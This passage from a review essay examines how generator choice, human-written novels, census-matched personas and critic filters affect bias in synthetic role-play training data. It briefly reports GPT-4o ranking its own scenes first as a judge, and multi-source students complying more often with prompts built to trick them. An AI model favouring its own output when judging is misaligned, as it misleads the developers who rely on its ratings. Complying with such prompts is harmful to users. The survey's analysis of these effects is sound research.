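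Answer length can't be the main reason the multi-source data had an advantage on human text. The human answers were very short, so shorter training answers could have helped, but the advantage appeared with small, medium and large generators. With the small generators, the multi-source answers were shorter than Llama's alone, at about 213 tokens against 248. The lengths were almost equal with the medium generators, and the multi-source answers were longer with the large ones.

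A bigger problem is that the single-source 8B student was trained on its own output, while three-quarters of the multi-source data came from other model families. The improvement may therefore come from training on any other family's output, not from using several sources. Training one student only on Gemma's answers, another only on Qwen's and a third only on Falcon's would settle this. If each did as well as the four-generator student, the number of sources wouldn't matter.

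The evidence on variety of wording is less consistent. Students trained on data from four generators repeated themselves less within single answers in every comparison, but only two of the four differences were significant by the study's test. Across answers, the four-generator 8B student was slightly less varied than the single-source one (53.0 against 53.7), while the 70B students were more varied with four generators. Repetition across answers matters more for role-play, because users notice when every character has the same catchphrase.

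Variety of meaning hardly changed. Schaffelder and Gatt measured it by the average distance between the embeddings of a model's answers and found no significant differences in the trained student models. The answers were to different questions, so most of the variety comes from the questions, and the measure may miss a narrowing in the views a student model expresses.

The generators also all had narrower vocabularies than the human writers. Schaffelder and Gatt's fitted curves give about 64,000 different words or word pieces in the first million of the human answers, compared with about 42,000 to 48,000 for the twelve models. A mixture would have a somewhat larger vocabulary than any one of its sources, but no single model comes close to the human figure.

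The judging test separates a fault specific to Llama from one that the models share. Llama's preference for its own summaries was lower with four generators than with one in every comparison. Schaffelder and Gatt also measured the preference for any model's summary over a human one, which was 0.620 in the 70B judge before training. With large generators, it was 0.613 after both single-source and multi-source training. With medium generators, it was 0.613 after single-source training and 0.608 after multi-source training. Using several sources clearly lowered it only with small generators, from 0.598 to 0.488.

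With small generators, multi-source students gave fewer harmful answers than single-source ones. But with medium and large generators, the multi-source students complied more often with prompts designed to trick them. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that models from different companies refuse in different ways, which gives the student conflicting signals about when to refuse. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of variety from that of combining models with different safety training. Another limitation is that a language model scored the harmfulness of the answers. Even so, a developer who mixes medium or large generators should retest the student's refusals.

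The study used single questions and answers, not conversations, and low-rank adaptation may have limited how far the student models moved towards the data. It did not measure social bias, factual error or role-play, so its results on human text and self-preference are only indirect evidence about them.

### Does a mixture do better than its best source?

Drawing dialogue from several models usually didn't reduce the problem in Feuer and Hegde's *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025). They had more than 50 open-weight models respond to the same real users' conversations, then trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the responses. In the mixing test, each copy learned from 500,000 conversations, so those trained on several models' responses had no more data than those trained on one model's.

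Feuer and Hegde tested models on chat, knowledge and following instructions. On average, a model trained on Llama-3.1-8B's output scored 0.37, one trained on Qwen2-7B's scored 0.35, and one trained on half of each scored 0.36. With two larger generators, the single-source models scored 0.37 and 0.36, and the mixed one scored 0.36. On individual tests, the mixed models sometimes scored higher or lower than both single-source models. Feuer and Hegde conclude that developers should look for the best generator instead of blending several.

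This result is what averaging predicts, and the comparison avoids the confusion in Schaffelder and Gatt's design because it also includes a separate student for each source. However, the tests measure general ability. A student gains nothing from having an ability halfway between those of two generators, but averaging might bring it closer to the truth if one generator invents too many women and the other too few.

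Feuer and Hegde's data also show a clear model-specific habit. In 80 answers, Qwen2.5-72B used bold type 741 times and its student 808 times, while Llama-3.3-70B used it 406 times and its student 331. Feuer and Hegde didn't report the mixed student's formatting, which would have shown whether such a habit averages out.

Using several source models may matter more when models are trained repeatedly on generated text. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled the copies' output and divided it among them again for the next. A single model was best at first, but over ten rounds the groups of four had the lowest average perplexity on the original text. Adding 10% human text in each round mainly helped the single model and didn't cancel the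 advantage of using more models.

Each copy in a larger group received a smaller share of the text, so the single model's early lead isn't evidence against using several models to write role-play data. A developer can add a generator without shrinking the dataset. The larger groups' later advantage is more relevant to developers whose data pass through several generations of models. But Hodel and West used very small models and measured only how well they predicted text, so a shared social bias could have persisted without affecting the result.

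The effect of adding models also depends on whether they keep training. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, studied models that describe pictures and models that draw them. They found that adding another model to the loop could make the decline worse if it too kept learning from generated data. Adding a model trained on human data, with its weights fixed, helped. A commercial generator normally stays fixed while it writes one dataset, but its successor may have learned from text that other models wrote.

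### More characters are not more generators

A dataset can look varied because it has thousands of characters, many differently worded prompts or a high sampling temperature. None of these does the same job as a second generator. Suppose a developer counts the women among *n* generated nurses. The expected squared error in their share is then

*c*² + *s*²/*k* + *v*/*n*

where *v* is the chance variation of a single profile. If about 90% of the nurses are women, *v* is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The table uses the same invented values for *c* and *s* as before.

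| Generators | Nurse profiles | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.108 |

Drawing a hundred times as many nurse profiles from the same generator barely reduces the error, because the extra profiles all have the same slant. More personas do give the student model useful practice with more kinds of people. They can also correct the mix of people in the data if they come from a better source than the generator, such as a census.

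Rewording the prompt can make one generator's output more varied, but perhaps less than it seems. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts for metaphors, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied, as measured by their embeddings. Under the strongest two, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled.

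Raising the sampling temperature pulls every choice between two options towards an even split, regardless of the real proportion. Raising it to 2 would cut a generator's share of female nurses from 97% to 85%, which is too low if the true figure is 88%. A higher temperature can also damage the writing. In Hodel and West's experiment, a temperature of 2 made the groups with several models much worse.

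Hu and colleagues tested variety within one model's output separately from variety across models. In one set of runs, the same model generated data at five different settings, and in another, different models supplied part of the data. A role-play study of mixing models would also need to test the two separately.

### What role-play projects do

Many role-play datasets use a single model to write dialogue for a wide variety of characters. *SpeechRole* (2025), a dataset for characters that talk aloud, has 98 roles, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations for all of them. The project removed dialogues that were too similar to each other, which reduces repetition but does not remove a bias that dissimilar dialogues share.

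Other projects use two models in different roles. In *OmniCharacter* (2025), one language model plays the character while another plays the user or a second character. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* describes a similar arrangement with 25 characters, each with one version for male users and one for female users. If the student model trains only on the character's lines, the lines it learns to produce still come from a single model. RoleLLM used both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but they come from the same company and probably share many habits.

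No published role-play study seems to have compared students trained on one generator with students trained on several. In such a study, if one generator wrote all the nurses and another all the villains, each type of character would still have a single source, so the generators' biases and errors would not average out. Assigning generators at random within each type, as Schaffelder and Gatt did with their questions, avoids this.

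The profiles should also have a uniform format. If one generator's profiles always begin with a name and another's with an age, the student can learn a separate set of habits for each format instead of the average. Mixing could also teach the student to give men and women different styles of speech, because in an equal mixture of profiles from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 3B, all the women would come from GPT-3.5 and nearly all the men from Llama.

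Mixing generators is harder for role-play than for general questions because a character should sound like the same person throughout. Four generators may give Maureen, the nurse from Cork, four different voices. One generator could instead write all of Maureen's lines while others write other nurses. The student would then train on several models' portrayals of nurses without learning to change a nurse's personality between replies. This wouldn't work for a model trained to play only one person, such as Beethoven, so its developer would have to choose between a consistent voice and a mixture of sources.

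## Do human-written sources, population data and filters help more?

Human-written dialogue, unlike a mixture of generators, can correct faults that all generators share. It is less clear how much it improves a role-play model, because the difference was only 0.6 points out of 100 in the best-matched comparison. Population data can correct which people appear in a dataset but not how they talk, and a filter removes only the faults it can detect.

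### What CoSER takes from novels

Wang and colleagues took the top 1,000 titles on Goodreads' "Best Books Ever" list and built CoSER from the 771 whose text they obtained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went through the books in sections and picked out 29,798 conversations containing 392,298 lines, with the speech taken from the novels themselves.

Claude supplied much of the rest, writing the character profiles, scene descriptions and speakers' motives and inferring some thoughts and actions that the novels left out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that novels state few thoughts directly and that the inferred ones hardly capture a character's more complicated thinking. The student learns to produce thoughts and actions along with speech, so it can still pick up the generator's biases and errors. Half of the training text is general-purpose material from Tulu 3, a public collection that includes answers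 written by language models.

To test a model, Wang and colleagues have it play every character in a scene from a novel. GPT-4o then compares the result with the original and lists the flaws, giving each a severity *v* from 1 to 5. On each of four measures, including character fidelity and how human the characters seem, the score is

*s* = 100 − 5Σ*v* + 1.5*n*

where *n* is the number of turns. The last term makes up for the extra flaws that a longer scene naturally contains. A scene of 14 turns with flaws adding up to 12 would score 100 − 60 + 21 = 61.

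CoSER-70B, the larger of the two CoSER models, averaged 59.06 on this test, compared with 55.49 for LLaMA-3.1-70B, the model it started from. A version trained without thoughts scored only 56.04, so most of the improvement depended on the thoughts, which Claude had partly written. However, when no model expressed thoughts during the test, the version trained without them kept about half of the improvement.

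### Why the Higgs comparison is weak

Wang and colleagues emphasize that Higgs-Llama-3-70B, a model trained on synthetic dialogue, scored 54.74, slightly below LLaMA-3.1-70B. They conclude from this that authentic dialogue matters. The table shows their results on other tests.

| Test | LLaMA-3.1-70B | Higgs-Llama-3-70B | CoSER-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting a scene from the start | 55.49 | 54.74 | 59.06 |
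| Acting a scene after three original lines | 62.84 | 64.36 | 65.48 |
| Personality, trait by trait | 72.16 | 74.52 | 75.80 |
| Personality, all traits right | 31.25 | 28.12 | 34.38 |
| Choices that characters make | 86.48 | 74.03 | 93.47 |
| Motives for characters' actions | 61.30 | 60.12 | 64.49 |

Higgs is built on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, so its score should be compared with Llama 3's, which Wang and colleagues don't report. Higgs and CoSER-70B also learned from different scenes and different amounts of data. Any of these differences could explain a better or worse result for Higgs.

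The deficit itself is also doubtful. On the main test it is 0.75 points, less than the variation of about 1.3 points between Higgs's own runs. On scenes from books that CoSER's training left out, it shrinks to 0.11 points. Higgs scores higher than LLaMA-3.1-70B when the models receive three original lines to start from, perhaps because those lines show them the expected style. The scores for getting all of a character's traits right correspond to 10, 9 and 11 characters out of 32, so Higgs and LLaMA differ by one character. Higgs is far behind only on characters' choices.

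CoSER-70B does better than LLaMA-3.1-70B on every row, and its lead on the main test is as large for unfamiliar books as for those it trained on. Training on this mixture of novelists' speech and Claude's additions therefore helps, but this comparison doesn't test whether generated speech would have helped as much.

### The same scenes with two writers

Wang and colleagues report a better comparison in CoSER's appendix but give it much less attention. They had GPT-4o write its own dialogue for 200 scenes from novels, then fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-3.1-8B on the novelists' dialogue and another on GPT-4o's. On 100 new scenes, the copy trained on the novelists' dialogue scored 55.3 and the other scored 54.7.

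This experiment comes close to the test needed to show inheritance, because the student and the scenes were the same. It shows no clear advantage for human dialogue. Published scores for models of this size vary by about 0.6 to 1.4 points between runs, and Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs for this experiment.

The dialogues themselves differed much more than the students trained on them. DeepSeek-R1, as the judge, gave the novelists' dialogue 85.1 and GPT-4o's 76.2. The gap between the students may be smaller because 200 scenes are too few to change a model much, and a larger experiment might find a wider one. The test also scores only acting quality, so the second copy could have picked up GPT-4o's stock phrases or social biases without losing many points.

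### Human writers against Gemini

In *Operation Veja*, Liu, Kumdam and colleagues (2026) compared human and generated dialogue for one character, Makise Kurisu, a guarded young neuroscientist in the Japanese game *Steins;Gate*. Fifteen people each imagined talking to her at some point in a ten-day story. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote conversations for the same story with 20 invented users. A related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared 100 pairs of dialogues for the more convincing Kurisu, without being told which was human. It chose the human dialogue 43 times and the generated dialogue 28 times, with 29 ties.

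Excluding ties, human writers won 43 of 71 comparisons, or 61%. Liu and colleagues call this significant, but a judge with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. Reaching the usual 5% level would have taken 45 wins. The 100 comparisons also drew on only 15 writers, so they aren't all independent. The judge's instructions offered only two answers, A or B, and Liu and colleagues don't explain where the ties came from.

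The human writers also had a detailed profile of Kurisu's values, experiences, judgments and abilities, which the paper doesn't list among Gemini's instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design mixes the effects of the profile and human authorship. A third set, written by Gemini with the same profile, would have separated the two. Some of Gemini's losses also had simple causes, such as a dialogue the judge rejected because Kurisu isn't known to speak Chinese, a mistake an ordinary check could catch. Liu and colleagues tested only the dialogues and didn't train a student model on them.

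*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) provides stronger evidence that people prefer human-written replies. The study used a negotiation exercise from a company that sells communication training. A LLaMA 3 model, fine-tuned on 90 training scenarios, wrote an alternative to each of the 23 replies in the human script. For 20 of the 23, fewer than half of the participants who saw both versions preferred the model's. Ratings of the human replies rose during the conversation, while ratings of the model's fell. The difference in overall quality shifted towards the human replies by about 0.03 points per turn on a five-point scale, or roughly 0.6 points over the whole exercise.

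Part of this decline may come from the study's design, since the trainee's lines followed a script written to fit the human replies. The study shows that a fine-tuned model can fall short of human writers over a long conversation. But it has no second student trained on generated dialogue, so it doesn't show which training data would have made the model better.

### Can a generator write a character it can't play?

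Liu and colleagues argue that a model can write good training data for a character only if it can already portray that character. The character Kurisu, for example, wants to share what she knows but also to seem professional and guarded, and they believe no current model can portray this conflict. A generator will make her either too rude or too open, and a student model trained on its examples will have the same limit.

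The argument is too strong as a general rule. In Yi and colleagues' tests, models played villains less well than paragons but didn't fail completely. A generator that is weak on average can also produce some good attempts. If it balances Kurisu's two wishes in one attempt out of ten, a developer who can recognise the good attempts can build a dataset from them. The request matters too. Jun and colleagues more than doubled one model's fidelity score for immoral casts by strengthening the immoral side of the characters.

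A student model can also outperform its generator in some respects. The Ditto students were all more recognisable as their characters than their generators were, though they generally did worse on knowledge.

The argument works better for behaviour that is almost entirely missing, for which human text is the obvious source. In Kazemi and colleagues' generated bullying chats, for example, the victims' friends almost never joked, unlike those in the real teenagers' chats. Selecting the best attempts would mean discarding almost all of them, and the few jokes that turned up might not resemble the teenagers' jokes.

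### What human text gets wrong

Good human dialogue takes a lot of work to obtain. Liu and colleagues describe their own method as labour-intensive even for a single character, and question how well it would scale. Extracting dialogue from novels takes less work, but many novels are under copyright. Wang and colleagues release the extracted data without the full text of the books, restrict it to research and tell users to obtain permission for anything they derive from it. A commercial developer would need to settle those rights before training.

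Fiction also has its own biases. *Gone with the Wind*, whose enslaved characters are notorious racial stereotypes, is eleventh on CoSER's list of selected books. Bian and colleagues' counts from Google Books suggest that books in general mention professionals far more often than manual workers. A student that learns these biases from novels hasn't inherited them from a generator, but they affect users in the same way.

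A novelist may give a character more depth than a language model does. Wang and colleagues describe a scene from *A Dance with Dragons* in which a crowd humiliates the queen Cersei Lannister. CoSER-70B played her with the suppressed anger of the original, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on her usual arrogance. The team chose this single scene, so it illustrates the possible benefit but doesn't show how common it is.

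Novels contain few outright villains. When Yi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro label 54,591 portrayals from CoSER, it classed only 2.6%, or about 1,400, as villains. A developer could show the student those examples more often. The shortage is also less serious because 27.5% of the portrayals, or about 15,000, were of egoists, the kind of character where generators start to fail. The models' fidelity fell most between flawed but good characters and egoists. Yi and colleagues suggest using the data for training but didn't train a student on it.

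Good scenes also often show people acting out of character, as when a brave character is frightened. Researchers who sampled 800 scenes from a collection of Harry Potter dialogue found that 69.68% departed from the predefined character profiles and 50.69% from the expected style. Pairing such scenes with a fixed profile teaches the student to ignore the profile, whether the dialogue is human-written or generated. Limiting each profile to what the scene shows would reduce the mismatch, but using a language model to rewrite the profiles could again introduce that model's bias.

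Liu and colleagues add that dialogue in novels leaves out much of what a role-play model needs. Characters seldom explain their reasoning aloud, and their childhoods usually appear in the narration. Training data that contains only the speech therefore has few examples of people drawing on their past. CoSER has Claude infer the missing reasoning, so its dataset of human-written dialogue also contains a model's version of what the characters were thinking.

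### Matching characters to a population

Population data can correct a generator's choice of characters without people having to write dialogue. Sparrenberg, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tried this with personality in *Correcting Systematic Bias in LLM-Generated Dialogues Using Big Five Personality Traits*. They had GPT-4o-mini write dialogues from Big Five scores (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) that followed the population's distribution. The personalities in the dialogues departed from that distribution, especially at the extremes. Rescaling the scores in the prompts brought the personalities closer to it.

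Suppose, as an invented example, that a generator moves everyone halfway towards the middle of a scale from 1 to 5. A prompt with score *x* then produces a character with the score

3 + 0.5(*x* − 3)

To get a character who scores 4 for extraversion, the developer has to ask for a 5. A character who scores 4.5 would require a 6, which is off the scale. Rescaling can therefore correct moderate distortion, but it can't create personalities that the generator doesn't produce at any setting. Sparrenberg and colleagues' result applies to the dialogues, not to a student model trained on them.

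Census figures can guide the choice of each persona's age, sex, occupation and region. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains 6 million synthetic Americans, whose distribution NVIDIA checked against the US Census. The wider *Nemotron-Personas* collection has another 6 million personas for Japan and 21 million for India, and also covers Singapore. Training data built from a set like this should include far more farmhands and pensioners than data built from personas a language model generates without census figures.

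A set of personas can match the population on each characteristic separately but still get the combinations wrong. For example, a set of 10,000 personas could include the correct numbers of women (5,000) and nurses (200), but all 200 nurses could be women when the correct number is 176. A developer has to check the share of women within each occupation as well as in the whole set.

Correcting a finished dataset by discarding profiles can waste much of it. If 97 of 100 generated nurses are women and the target is 88%, the developer can keep all three men but only 22 of the women, and has to discard the other 75. Drawing each profile's sex from census data before the generator writes anything avoids this.

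The text of the profiles is harder to correct. Simulated elections still drifted left when the profiles drew on census records, and the student model got worse at recognising women's professions even though most of the generated job biographies were about women.

NVIDIA warns that models trained on synthetic data inherit biases when the data don't reflect the people of a region. The company trains its own Nemotron models on the personas, but that isn't evidence that the personas reduce bias. Testing this would require training a second copy of the same model on personas that aren't matched to the population. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan-Extended* also notes that it includes only adults and that the available data and the complexity of its statistical model limit what it can represent.

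A census is also a poor guide for some role-play. It has no figures for fictional characters such as wizards. A group that makes up 0.5% of the population would get only 50 of 10,000 personas, which may be too few for a student model to learn to play its members as individuals. A developer might include more of them and use the census only to check the details within the group, not its size.

### Does more variety produce a better student?

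Stolte and Fetzer (2026), in *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, trained a student model on dialogue with sampled characters. They generated German conversations between clinicians and patients about sexually transmitted infections. In the varied version, a program randomly chose the personas, conversation style, patient's health literacy and other settings, and planned the order of topics.

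They converted each conversation into an embedding and measured how many independent directions the differences between conversations took. The measure, called the participation ratio, is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the amount of variation in direction *i*. If all the variation lies in one direction, the result is 1, and if it is spread equally over ten, the result is 10. With 51 conversations from each set, the simpler version scored 9.2 and the varied one 23.3. A collection of real exchanges between doctors and patients scored 24.3, although its conversations were much shorter and in English.

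Stolte and Fetzer then fine-tuned Apertus 8B, an open model, to fill in a medical form from a conversation. It completed 52.5% of the fields correctly before fine-tuning, 57.5% after training on 51 simpler dialogues and 64.8% after training on 51 varied ones. The comparison may favor the varied dialogues, because the test conversations were generated by the same procedure as they were. The simpler dialogues also followed an older version of the form, and each fine-tuned model was trained only once.

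This student model learned to extract facts from dialogue, whereas a role-play model learns to produce the dialogue. Variety could help with both tasks, but Stolte and Fetzer warn that the generator still shapes the language and medical content, and that a student model may learn the generator's biases.

### What a critic can remove

Many pipelines add a critic, a language model that reads the generator's attempts and keeps the better ones. How well this works depends on how often the critic keeps faulty and sound dialogues. If it keeps a share *k*_f of the faulty ones and *k*_s of the sound ones, then

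odds of a fault after filtering = odds before × *k*_f / *k*_s

The table applies this to a dataset in which 20% of the dialogues have some fault. All the numbers are invented.

| Critic | Faulty dialogues kept | Sound dialogues kept | Faulty share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the fault | 30% | 90% | 8% |
| Misses the fault | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Prefers the fault | 90% | 60% | 27% |

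A critic built on the generator's own model can still be useful, because spotting a contradiction is often easier than avoiding one, particularly when the critic has the source text. Such a critic might flag a character who gives her mother a different name than before. It is much less likely to flag a mild-mannered villain if the same model rates that as a good villain.

CoSER's evaluation suggests what such a critic would keep. Human raters and two judge models scored scenes played by several models, including these three.

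| Scenes played by | Human raters, out of 10 | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER-70B | 6.8 | 57.4 | 50.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 58.5 | 48.4 |

GPT-4o ranked its own scenes first, but people ranked them last of the three sets compared. A developer who used GPT-4o to choose the best version of each scene would probably keep too many of its own. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people's preferences between models 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.6% for GPT-4o. A simple count of words shared with the original dialogue agreed 75.3% of the time, so comparison with a human-written reference can match people's preferences better than a sophisticated judge like GPT-4o does.

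A critic from another company helps catch faults peculiar to the generator, but it may miss faults that most models share, so any critic is worth checking against human judgments. Lu and colleagues did this before using Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge further training scenarios, and found that it agreed closely with their participants. They used it to evaluate replies, not to select training data, so their study doesn't show that a student model would have improved.

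A critic that reads one dialogue at a time can't detect that a dataset has too few male nurses. Finding that bias requires counting nurses by gender across all the dialogues, and correcting it requires a reference such as a census.

### Generating only the user's side

Another option is to take the replies from human-written text instead of generating them. *DocTalk* (Lee, Bonab and colleagues, 2025) turned Wikipedia articles into 730,707 conversations. It used paragraphs from related articles as the assistant's answers, and a Mistral model wrote only the questions that lead to them. A role-play developer could likewise use a character's lines from a novel, or interviews with real nurses for a character such as Maureen.

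Lee and colleagues continued training Mistral-7B on a mixture containing these conversations. The model scored 0.38 out of 1 on a test that requires keeping track of earlier questions, compared with 0.34 after training on a mixture with ordinary Wikipedia articles. They did not test role-play or social bias, and they acknowledge that some risk of false statements remains.

The generated questions have flaws too. Because the generator is given the answer first, it can write questions that rely on knowledge a real user wouldn't have. In one DocTalk conversation, the user asks which rankings placed a medical school highest in 2023 and 2020, as if they knew the answer covered those two years. Every question also has a ready answer, so the student model isn't trained to say it doesn't know or to ask what the user meant.

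Training only on the character's lines, as CoSER does, would stop the student model from learning to copy the questions, but the model would still learn to reply as if users were unusually well informed. Using questions from real users would avoid this, but someone would have to find or write a human reply to each one.
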